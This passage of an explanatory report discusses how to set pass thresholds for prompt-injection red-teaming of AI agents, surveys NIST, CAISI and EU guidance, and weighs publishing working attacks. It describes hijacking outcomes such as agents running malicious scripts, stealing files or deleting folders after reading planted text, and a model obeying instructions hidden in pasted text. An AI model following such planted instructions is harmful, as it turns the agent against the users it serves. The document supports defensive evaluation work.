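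A single limit also treats all harms alike. The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. CAISI found a similar need to distinguish between harms in its 2025 hijacking tests. Making an agent run a malicious script was both easy and dangerous. Mass file theft succeeded less often but was still serious enough to need a defence.

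A better rule is to specify the attacker, the number of attempts, the safeguards and a limit for each type of harm before testing begins. The developer then compares the upper end of the confidence interval with the limit. If Larkspur's limits within 50 attempts were 10% for reversible harm and 1% for running an attacker's program, it would meet the first but not the second. Using the upper end prevents a developer from passing by testing very little, because meeting a 1% limit would take about 370 independent cases even if no attack succeeded.

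A single number still has advantages. Customers can compare it easily, and managers under commercial pressure have fewer limits to relax, although setting the limits in advance largely addresses that problem. A single number is also enough to check whether a new version does worse than the last one on the same cases and attacks.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers parts of this list, but much of it is in draft or concerns other kinds of test. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft recommends that evaluators estimate uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual test items and qualify their claims. It lists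 releasing run records as an emerging practice. But it deals mainly with measuring what models can do, and CAISI expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation.

CAISI's most relevant advice is still its 2025 article on agent hijacking, which favours adapting attacks, reporting results separately for each goal and repeating attempts. The article doesn't set a pass mark or a standard number of attempts.

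CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

Under its new name, the centre helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It recommends steps that would also help in a red-teaming exercise, such as monitoring agents, preserving evidence and checking containment before work resumes. However, it defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent's action, which excludes hijacking through planted text.

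*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a NIST draft open for comment until December 18, offers a common vocabulary for threat models. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other features. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote it. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and is meant to inform later practice guides. NIST has also been preparing security controls for agents and, as of May, planned to finalise them by 2027 (Washington Technology, *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, 2026).

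*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, but some of its advice still applies, such as defining in advance what a test measures, comparing automated scores with human judgements on a sample, and recording every change to the procedure.

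In the EU, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic (very large-scale) risk, but not to AI systems as such. Its third appendix requires evaluations to be internally valid, relevant to real conditions and reproducible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must use up-to-date methods suited to likely misusers and to the model's expected use, and these methods can include adjusting the model's tools and surrounding software.

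The code also requires independent outside evaluation, but Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator fail. Evaluators should have adequate access, for example to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version would provide half of the comparison with and without safeguards.

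It is less clear how far the code covers ordinary injection attacks. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies that follow the code. Its headings for unacceptable risks are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A planted comment that makes an agent delete one user's folder doesn't obviously belong under any of these. The template does include safety margins and reassessment after material changes, which correspond to cautious thresholds and retest triggers. Following the code is optional. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026.

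### Whether to publish the attacks

Reproducibility raises a difficult question for red-teaming, because the material needed to repeat a test may also help someone attack a real user. Saban argues for publication, and the argument can be set out as follows:

1. An ASR depends on the exact text of the attack.
2. A description of the technique isn't enough to recreate that text.
3. Nobody can check a result that they can't recreate.
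4. Therefore, researchers should publish the text or the model that wrote it.

Good evidence supports premise 1. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which presenting the same data leak differently raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%. Premise 2 is true of exact text, but an adaptive attacker's ASR depends on its whole search, and replaying only the texts that worked would not reproduce the search's failures or cost. Premise 3 is the weakest, because an independent tester can check a result without making the attacks public. Even published attacks may not be enough to check a result if the developer has retired the model, as Saban's audit found.

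Saban follows this advice even for attacks that work, and published the malicious skill files that worked on coding agents. Damianakis and Psounis also released the attacks that AutoPI generated.

The argument from misuse leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. Publishing a working attack helps people who couldn't have written it themselves.
2. Vulnerable agents will remain in use after publication.
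3. The people who can fix the weakness can receive the attack privately.
4. Therefore, researchers should withhold the text.

Premise 1 is convincing for a general template that works in many settings, but less so for text that names a particular file on a test machine. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* supports Premise 2. It reports that attacks that worked on robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Publishing an attack after one developer has fixed its model could therefore still endanger other companies' users. Premise 3 holds for large developers with a relationship to the testers, but a small company that builds harnesses or a student working on a defence may never receive the attack.

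If developers train a model on published attacks, its score on those attacks may improve much more than its resistance to others. Damianakis and Psounis describe a related problem at Anthropic, where training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. Training on known attacks is still worthwhile because it can fix real weaknesses, but it is a mistake to then use the same attacks as proof of general security.

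A fair test needs some attacks that no developer has seen. Keeping attacks from the public isn't enough if developers still receive them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, which the developer could then use for training.

Several compromises are possible:

| Option | What it allows | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved testers can repeat the attacks | Someone has to decide who qualifies |
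| Held-out attacks | Developers can't train on the test | Readers have to trust whoever runs it, and the attacks become outdated |
| Strategies without text | Other researchers can write similar attacks | Attackers can do the same |
| Delayed publication | Developers have time to fix the weakness | The original model may be gone by then |

The public competition combined several of these. Its organisers published the test software without most of the attack text, so that researchers could try their own attacks, and gave the full data only to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. In a separate programme, NIST tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the aim is a more objective assessment than public benchmarks provide.

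Releasing strategies without the planted text may still be risky. Xiong and colleagues found that the principles SIR learned also helped on new tasks, so a list of them could remain useful to attackers after later models have learned to resist the original wording. Releasing run records also requires care because they contain the planted text.

The public report of a pre-release evaluation should include the method, the result of every case, and run records with the attack text removed. The developer and an independent tester should receive the working attacks, and the tester should keep another set hidden from the developer. Researchers can publish old attack text once it no longer works on widely used agents. In the invented Larkspur example, an independent tester could replay one successful attack from each of the 16 broken cases for $32. Checking the other 184 cases would cost far more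 because the tester would have to repeat the search for attacks.
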